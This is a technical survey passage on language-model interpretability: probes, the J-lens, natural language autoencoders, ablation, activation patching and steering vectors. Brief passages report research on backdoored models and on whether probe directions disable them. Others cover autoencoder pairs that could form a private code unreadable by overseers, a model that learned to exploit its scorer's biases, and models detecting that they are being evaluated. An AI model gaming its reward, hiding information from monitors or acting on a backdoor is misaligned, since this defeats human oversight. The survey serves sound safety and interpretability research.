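One alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone when both sides already have the activations. A probe that memorises arbitrary labels needs many bits, even if it ends up accurate. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity before using this measure. Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

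### Information the model may not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activation contains information about a property, not that the model uses it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the second is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and every later layer uses only the first. A probe on the second number would always be right, yet setting that number to zero would leave the model's output unchanged.

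A recent experiment shows a similar gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on an unwanted behaviour. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. Steering along this direction turned off the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually wouldn't know the trigger. The probe may still be a good detector, but researchers need a separate causal test, such as ablation or steering, before they can say that a model uses what a probe detects.

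### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to label. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no labels because it uses the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U. It treats the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the unembedding. The result is a ranked list of tokens. This works reasonably well in late layers, since each layer adds to the residual stream and the last few additions leave much of it intact. It works less well earlier on, because the model may store the same concept along different directions at different depths.

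The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers do to an activation. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final activation at position t′, which can be the same position or a later one, changes by approximately

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The matrix in parentheses is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i in the final activation changes as number j in the earlier one rises. Every prompt and pair of positions gives a different Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations* averages them over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pre-training text:

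J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the unembedding takes the first number in the final activation as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". A middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the first number, and later layers swap the two numbers. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens reads the middle activation (2, 0) as 2 for "web" and 0 for "spider". The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which captures the swap and turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so "spider" gets 2 and "web" gets 0.

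In the prompt about an animal that spins webs, the idea of a spider raises the probability of "8" because the question is about legs. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should mostly cancel such question-specific effects, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

The tuned lens, a related method, uses a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it tended to skip intermediate steps and show the answer, so on the prompt about webs it would show "8" and miss "spider". They found the logit lens useful but somewhat less reliable than the J-lens, especially in earlier layers.

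In one demonstration, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model's visible output was just the copied sentence. They applied the J-lens partway through the word "crookedly". In successively deeper layers, the top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly".

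The J-lens takes some computation to set up, but only once per model. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, each layer needs one matrix with about 17 million entries. A reading then takes one multiplication by that matrix and one by the unembedding. To track a single word, researchers can use that word's vector as a ready-made probe instead of computing the full list.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. These vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors overlap and there are many ways to combine them into the same activation. Similar words have similar vectors, so a ranked list of tokens can fill up with near-synonyms.

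To get a shorter inventory, the researchers look for an approximation that uses only a few vectors, all with positive or zero weights:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of activations that such a sum can match exactly. The limit k is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers usually set it at 25 or less because they found that about 25 J-lens vectors were meaningfully active at a time. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and an algorithm approximates this point.

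This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. It can still strongly affect what the model reports. When the researchers swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of.

### What the word readout misses

The basic J-lens has a vector only for words that are single tokens. A name like "Golden Gate Bridge" normally takes several tokens, so the readout can indicate it only indirectly, through its parts or related words. The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. The readout is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

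A less obvious gap comes from the averaging itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the averaged response into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors are fractions between 0 and 1: ρ_τ is the share of the effect that survives averaging over later token positions, and ρ_c is the share of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts. With a = 2, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.5, the averaged response is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally far the other way in the rest, ρ_c and the averaged response are both zero, even if the model relies on the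 direction in every context.

The J-lens therefore favours features whose effects are large, steady and similar across contexts. It is more likely to pick up a document's overall topic than a word's part of speech, which changes from one token to the next. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that J-lens directions were more consistent across positions and contexts than random directions. They also showed that a direction's prominence in the lens does not indicate how much of the activations' variance it explains, which is consistent with the J-space accounting for only a small share of that variance. They propose variants of the lens for features that change faster.

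In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used grammatical information in both cases, but the J-lens showed it only when the task required naming it. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A probe trained on parts of speech could be a better choice here.

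### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose, so it isn't limited to single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is text.

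It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description. It runs the text through the early layers of the network, up to the layer the activation came from, and converts the result into an estimate of the activation. Training tries to minimise

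L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbalizer's description of h, and R turns that description back into an activation. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients do not pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. For open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and compared their rewards, much as Olmo 3's training compares several answers to one prompt.

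The verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the model. Before any further training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never seen a middle-layer activation in place of a word. To give the two copies a warm start, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 excerpts of text and asked what a language model would be tracking at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the pair explained about 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%.

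The reconstruction error doesn't reward readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. Writing quality still declined during training.

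The computation required seriously limits this method. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is then about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token text means generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer texts and apply the method to selected positions instead.

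The choice of layer also matters. The researchers studied a model that they knew had learned to exploit the biases of the system scoring its answers. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle produced terms for that general motive. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but didn't produce terms for the general motive.

### Which statements to trust

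The descriptions contain many false statements. To find out which kinds of statement were reliable, the team ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted statements about that text from the descriptions and checked each one against the original.

Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder's description correctly identified records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Most false statements were similarly related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

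On average, removing a true statement from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The researchers instead read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to details that appear at several positions.

All of these checks concern the input text, which researchers can look up. But researchers often want to know what a model has inferred and not written, which they can only test indirectly. For instance, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being in an evaluation more often when researchers steered the model towards that idea, and usually less often when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare conditions, but it does not show that any single statement about the model's thinking is correct.

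The warm start raises a further doubt because its summaries are another model's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the effect of changing these guesses for autoencoders of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoders were somewhat resistant to irrelevant statements and to a prevailing sentiment in the guesses. But one that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as those that started from plausible ones, even though 99.3% of the statements it went on to write were implausible. Although nobody would choose this starting point in practice, the result shows that a description can carry enough information to rebuild an activation without being true in the ordinary sense.

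Control tasks exposed a similar problem in probes. A probe with a large hidden layer can memorise labels, and a verbalizer, which is a full language model, can fill in details that usually go with a theme. The J-lens is less able to add unsupported details because it applies the same matrix to every activation at a given layer.

Asking a direct question can make the problem worse. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some from their verbalizers, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by around 10% in either direction. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can base its answer on the question rather than the activation, so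 it is stronger evidence if a description brings up the same subject unprompted.

### Detectors that need no labels

Researchers who have no labelled examples of what they want to detect can use neurons to detect it. To detect harmful text, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and a J-lens reading of its output vector. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection.

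Trained classifiers usually still did better, probably because they can weigh every number in an activation and learn from labels which combinations matter. Using neurons without training a classifier is most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has yet collected examples of it. It also gives people a short list of units to inspect when the detector makes a mistake.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on labelled text but limited each probe to k neurons. By varying k, they could measure how widely a model spreads a property across its neurons. If a probe works with only a handful of neurons, researchers can test those neurons, whereas a probe that needs hundreds suggests that the property is widely distributed.

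### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the activation contain a property I can label? | Linear probe with a control task | Labelled examples, including some from a different source | Detecting something that merely accompanies the property |
| Does this property appear anywhere in a large volume of live text? | Linear probe | Labelled examples, then one dot product per reading | Failing on unfamiliar kinds of text |
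| Which unspoken words is the model disposed to say? | J-lens | One averaged matrix per layer | Missing phrases and concepts the model uses without naming |
| What might be going on, when I don't know what to look for? | Natural language autoencoder | Costly training and about 500 tokens per reading | Invented details |
| Can I detect a topic without labelled examples? | Selected neurons | Neuron descriptions or J-lens readings | Lower accuracy than a trained classifier |
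| Does the model use the property? | Ablation or steering, after one of the methods above | Access to the activations while the model runs | Side effects on other features |

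## Intervening while the model runs: causal tests and steering

A probe or a word readout can show that an activation contains information about spiders. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. They can remove part of an activation, replace the activation with one from another run, or swap one concept in it for another. Steering uses the same kind of edit, but its purpose is to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make its replies more cheerful.

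### Ablation

An ablation experiment compares two runs on the same prompt. The researcher first runs the model unchanged and records how strongly it favours the right answer. In the second run, they remove one component, let the later layers continue from the altered activation, and record the preference again. For a neuron, removal means setting its activation to a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many texts. For a direction d of length 1, it means subtracting the activation's projection onto d:

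h ← h − (h · d) d

The choice of fixed value matters. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, so the output may get worse even if the variation between 4 and 6 carries no information. Setting it to 5 removes only the variation.

If removing a component makes the output worse, the model depended on something in that component, though not necessarily on the concept the researcher had in mind. A component may also matter even if removing it changes nothing. When two neurons can each produce the answer alone, a researcher who removes them one at a time will see no effect and miss both.

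A large ablation can also damage the model in general, so researchers check that the model can still do some other tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words that the unedited model was likely to output next. The version that covered the most layers brought accuracy on two-step factual questions close to zero. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on mathematical word problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers' explanation is that a model has less need to hold intermediate results in its activations if it writes them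 down.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Take the prompt about the animal that spins webs, and a second prompt that differs only in describing an ant. The researcher runs the ant prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position. They then run the web prompt, replace its activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the later layers finish. To measure the effect, they can use m, the model's score for "8" minus its score for "6":

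effect = (m_web − m_patched) / (m_web − m_ant)

If m is 4 on the web prompt, −3 on the ant prompt and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so the patch moved the model halfway from one answer to the other. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the difference between the prompts matters. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiment on joining word fragments, copying one attention output closed 53% of a gap.

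Unlike a zero, the copied activation is one that the model produces itself. But it carries everything that differs between the two prompts at that place. If the answer changes, the activation may have supplied either the idea of an ant or the number 6, which earlier layers had already worked out.

A readout can help tell these apart. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in the J-lens's list was first 21, then 42 somewhat deeper in the network, and 49 only in the last layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

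### Exchanging "spider" for "ant"

A coordinate swap edits only the part of the activation that stands for two chosen concepts. It uses J-lens vectors, the directions that the lens assigns to individual words. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers find how much of each vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and put the result back:

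c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amounts of the two vectors that together best match the activation, and σ swaps those amounts. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors does not change.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). After the exchange, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). Projecting the original activation onto the "ant" vector would have misleadingly given 2.8 instead of 1, because the two vectors overlap.

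When the researchers made this swap at every token position of the prompt about webs, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Neither animal appears in the prompt, so later layers must have derived the number of legs from the concept they received, unless the "spider" vector itself contained a little of "8". To test this possibility, the researchers compared swapping the hidden concept with swapping the answer directly, at various depths. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model computes the answer from the concept.

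The swap made the matching answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These trials used 50 two-step questions of this type, with the replacement concept drawn at random from the same category. The swap also worked on a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended the next line with "coming fight". After the swap replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

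The failures are harder to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers reused the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked for different facts about the country. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-lens before the swap, as it was for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the vectors for those words poorly match how it represents them.

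A swap also shows a concept's role only in the task being tested. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both tasks, but only the model's answer about the author depended on it.

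### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

J-lens vectors capture only part of how a model represents a concept. To test whether the remainder matters, the researchers built a direction for each hidden concept without the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a J-space part, which is a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

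Across 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts changed the model's answer to match the swap in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the plain word vectors (60%). Swapping the leftover parts worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values during the run. The effect of the leftover parts therefore depended mostly on the J-space, apparently because later layers used them to rebuild the concept there.

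A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. However, these results come from questions that the model answers in words, and the Spanish passage shows that the model can do some other tasks without using the J-space.

### When a patch misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that patching along a single direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction to represent the concept. For example, in the two-number activation from the discussion of probes, the second number is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The first number affects the verb, but suppose it is 0 in both cases.

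Patching along v = (0.71, 0.71) can wrongly suggest that v stores the subject's number. The projection onto v is 0.71 for the plural activation (0, 1) and −0.71 for the singular activation (0, −1). Giving the singular run the plural run's projection means adding about 1.41v, or (1, 1), which turns (0, −1) into (1, 0). The first coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the model may switch to a plural verb as a result. The second coordinate tracks the subject's number but doesn't affect the verb, while the first affects the verb but doesn't track the subject's number. Patching along each coordinate separately would expose the error, because neither patch would change the verb.

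The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because a search can find such combinations. The risk is lower for J-lens vectors because the researchers compute them from general text rather than fitting them to the test questions. Splitting a direction into parts and holding some coordinates fixed, as they did with the J-space, also helps show which route an edit takes.

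A direction that changes the output in the intended way at one strength need not represent a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so they show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is among ordinary vectors.

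### Locating a fact and editing it

Patching can find the layers at which information about a fact affects the answer, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that this gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit to change the fact. The paper compared the layers that a patching method picked out for a fact with the layers where a weight edit changed that fact most successfully. One likely reason for the result is that patching follows the information the model already uses for one prompt, while an edit has to produce a new answer and can do so from any layer whose output reaches the later ones.

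A fact may also be spread over many neurons, with no single location. Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get such a fact wrong usually requires changing many of those neurons. Even when the neurons are easy to read, a researcher may not have found a small set of weights that would change the fact.

### Building a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to sound more joyful. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a standard procedure for joy and eleven other traits and topics:

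1. Generate 500 texts that express joy and 500 that do not. The contrasting texts can express the opposite, or come from an empty prompt.
2. Run all of them through the model, save the activations at one layer, and average them over the tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the mean of the contrasting texts from the mean of the joyful ones: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. On a new prompt, add a multiple of this vector at the same layer: h ← h + αv.

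The vector is the same difference of means that serves as a simple probe. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from joy. (Some methods add such a vector during training instead.)

The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, including ones that have nothing to do with joy. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can weaken steering. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single group of related topics. Steering with vectors from the second set scored 46% lower, and those vectors pointed largely toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85.

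Their remedy requires examples of several other concepts as well as the target. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along directions in which the target's activations vary a lot and those of the other concepts vary little. With the lopsided data, this reduced the loss from 46% to 12% without topic labels.

Some behaviours are hard to steer even when the data are balanced. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Earlier work had found that vectors which help on average often have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual questions. Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted reliable steering: the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions,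 and the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

Agreement between pairs can be measured by the cosine similarity of each pair's difference to the mean difference. If two pairs both differ by (2, 0), the mean is (2, 0) and each has a similarity of 1 with it. If they differ by (2, 0) and (0, 2), the mean is (1, 1) and each has a similarity of only 0.71. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Rephrasing the training prompts in seven ways gave vectors with different directions but similar performance, so better wording alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

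### Choosing tokens and layers

Small technical choices can determine whether a concept seems steerable at all. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) worked with 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and kinds of expert. They gave a model several hundred prompts, half of which began with an instruction, such as to act as someone afraid of marriage, and learned a vector that separated the prompts with the instruction from those without it.

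In Llama 3.1 8B's chat format, four tokens come just before the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers could steer about 75% of the fears with activations from the opening marker, but about 10% with activations from the closing marker, two tokens later. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99% compared with 73% for the opening marker.

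Their method uses attention to make these choices. At each layer, it takes the activation from whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction. This change alone raised the share of concepts they could steer from 49% to 78%. The method also replaces the yes-or-no training labels with the token's amount of attention to the instruction, because the same instruction affects some prompts much more than others. For example, an instruction to fear snakes changes the answer to a question about one's greatest fear, but not the answer to one about the colour of the sky. With both changes, they could steer about 95% of the concepts.

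They also used attention to rank the layers. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the top-ranked layers worked for far more concepts than steering the bottom-ranked ones. Finding where a concept is active therefore seems to help more with steering than Hase and colleagues found it to help with editing weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering all the layers worked best, while in a 70-billion-parameter model, steering about half of them worked nearly as well as the best choice.

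Steering also requires choosing which tokens to edit. Many methods add the vector to every token, including those the model writes, which can harm the text however carefully one picks the strength. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited only a few tokens of the prompt. The effect persists because later tokens attend to the edited ones. The researchers trained the direction and strength together, so they didn't have to tune the strength for each concept afterwards. The resulting vectors outperformed vectors applied to the whole sequence.

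### Choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, so a larger α can make some joyful words less likely. They saw the same pattern in real language models.

To see why, suppose the scores for the next word are 4 for "the", 2 for "happy" and −1 for "ecstatic". Each unit of α adds 1 to the score for "happy" and 2 to the score for "ecstatic", and does not change the score for "the".

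| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 88% |

As α increases, "happy" first becomes more likely and "the" less likely. Then "happy" becomes less likely as probability shifts to "ecstatic", the word that the vector boosts most. At very high strengths, αv is much larger than the rest of the activation, so a handful of words dominate the output whatever the prompt. With α at 200, the most likely words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

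The group also worked out what steering costs. For small α, the average loss on ordinary text rises by approximately

ΔL ≈ ½ · S · α²

where S measures how unevenly the vector affects the model's possible next words. There is no term in α alone, so steering in either direction makes the loss worse, and doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly. The real models the group tested, on a million tokens of web text, showed the same U-shaped curve near zero.

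These results suggest choosing α in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few words. Below that limit, they pick the strength at which the output expresses the trait most clearly while the rise in loss stays under a set threshold. The best value varies with the prompt, so one fixed α will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

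### Effect and damage compared with prompting

Asking a model to be joyful is much simpler than editing its activations, so steering has to be compared with a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

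score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a joyful and fluent reply that ignores the question gets 0. Prompting scored highest and fine-tuning second, both above steering vectors and directions from sparse autoencoders.

Steering has improved since then, though prompting still had the highest AxBench score in the comparison by Xenos and colleagues. Their results for Gemma 2 9B also include the Big Five personality traits and basic emotions, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

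| Method | AxBench concepts (0–2) | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Short prompt | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Steering did better than the prompt for tone and personality. The comparison somewhat favors steering, because the researchers tuned its settings for each concept, while the prompt was a short standard instruction. The advantage also varies between models. On Qwen3-8B, their steering method scored 86.3 for personality, compared with 85.8 for the prompt and 77.2 for the plain difference of means.

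AxBench measures damage only to relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on a wider set of measures, which included knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Their main prompting method had a language model write a short instruction for each concept. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, as changes on the same 0-to-2 scales:

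| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned vector with variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt and beat it on AxBench's overall score, but its replies lost more than four times as much relevance. The pattern held when the researchers averaged eleven kinds of side effect, on both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model. No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without doing more damage. Vectors trained on examples of the desired output generally offered a better trade-off between strength and damage than vectors computed as simple averages.

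When the researchers switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still produced the concept about as well, but replies lost more relevance with 11 of the 13 methods and more fluency with 9. Measuring only whether the replies expressed the concept would not have revealed this.

Steering retains one practical advantage over prompting, since α can vary continuously and produce stronger effects than a prompt does. In a 20-turn conversation test, Xenos and colleagues' method maintained both the concept and fluency and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted.

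### Steering with existing features and neurons

A researcher can also take a vector from a learned dictionary instead of building one from examples, but choosing the right entry is difficult. The prompt "What is the color of grass?" activates several entries that all seem to stand for green. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary notes, compares two of them. Both activate most strongly on text about green and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one made the model answer "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

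The two entries had different effects because they feed different later features. The entry that mattered feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other feeds features for the numerical colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second entry did change the answer, to the code for blue.

To test whether such connections help in general, the team gathered ten groups of three to five similar-looking entries, only one of which would steer a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the entries in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right entry first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each entry most, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each entry directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream features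 as well improved it to 0.355. The usual ways of labelling an entry are therefore little help in predicting whether it will steer, and much remains uncertain even when its connections are included. Ten groups is a small sample, however.

A neuron's output vector can also serve as a ready-made steering vector, and did about as well as trained ones in the tests by Shone and Dunlap. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, shows how much one neuron's vector can do. Its makers took each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, added and then subtracted its output vector w, and asked the model "Who are you?" They scaled the push to the length r of a typical activation at that layer:

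h ← h ± α · r · w / ‖w‖

They started with α = 1.25 and tried weaker pushes when the reply made no sense. In about 4% of replies (34,220 of 884,736), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron in layer 7 made it reply that it was a smallpox virus. A language model sorted the replies and no person has checked the labels, but 536 of 580 clear cases came out the same when they were run again in different batches.

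This push is about as large as the whole activation it changes, and far larger than what one neuron would normally contribute. The smallpox reply is therefore weak evidence that this neuron has anything to do with viruses when the model runs without intervention. Ablating the neuron while the model processes ordinary text about disease would be a better test.

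## Changing features through the choice of pre-training data

Steering changes a feature while the model runs, but the model learned that feature earlier, mostly during pre-training. A developer could therefore try to change a model's features by changing the text it learns from. Since 2025, several groups have removed, rewritten or added documents for this purpose. Most measured only how the resulting models behaved, so it is unclear whether any particular feature changed.

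### How features form

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can't easily follow a feature by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, because the dictionaries would not have matching entries. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activations x_c that the checkpoints produce for the same text and computes a single list of strengths:

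f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate set of directions:

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Each entry has one strength for a given text, but it can have a different direction at every checkpoint. If the direction's length is close to zero at one checkpoint, the entry contributes almost nothing there.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on the middle layers of three models, each with about a billion parameters. They looked for entries that help a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For each entry, they estimated how much setting it to zero would affect that choice at each checkpoint, took the absolute value, and divided it by the sum of the absolute values over the checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives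 the shares of some entries for Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the entry responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
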